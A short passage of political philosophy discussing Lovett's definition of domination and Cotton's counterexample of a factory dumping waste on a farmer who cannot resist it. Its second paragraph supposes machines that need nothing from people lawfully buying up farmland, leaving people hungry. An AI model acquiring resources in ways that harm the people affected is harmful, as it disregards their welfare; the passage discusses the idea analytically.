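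Under Lovett's definition, some serious harms aren't domination. Cotton describes a factory that dumps its waste on a poor farmer's land. The farmer can't pay the factory to stop, take it to court or threaten it, so the factory can ignore what the farmer does. Lovett's definition applies only where each side has to take account of the other, so the factory doesn't dominate the farmer, however much damage it does. Cotton thinks the dumping is obviously unjust and treats the case as a weakness in Lovett's theory of justice.

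If machines that needed nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them lawfully bought up the farmland, they would be in the factory's position. The people who went hungry would have a serious complaint, but it would be about food. More control over their own lives wouldn't help them much unless it also got them land.
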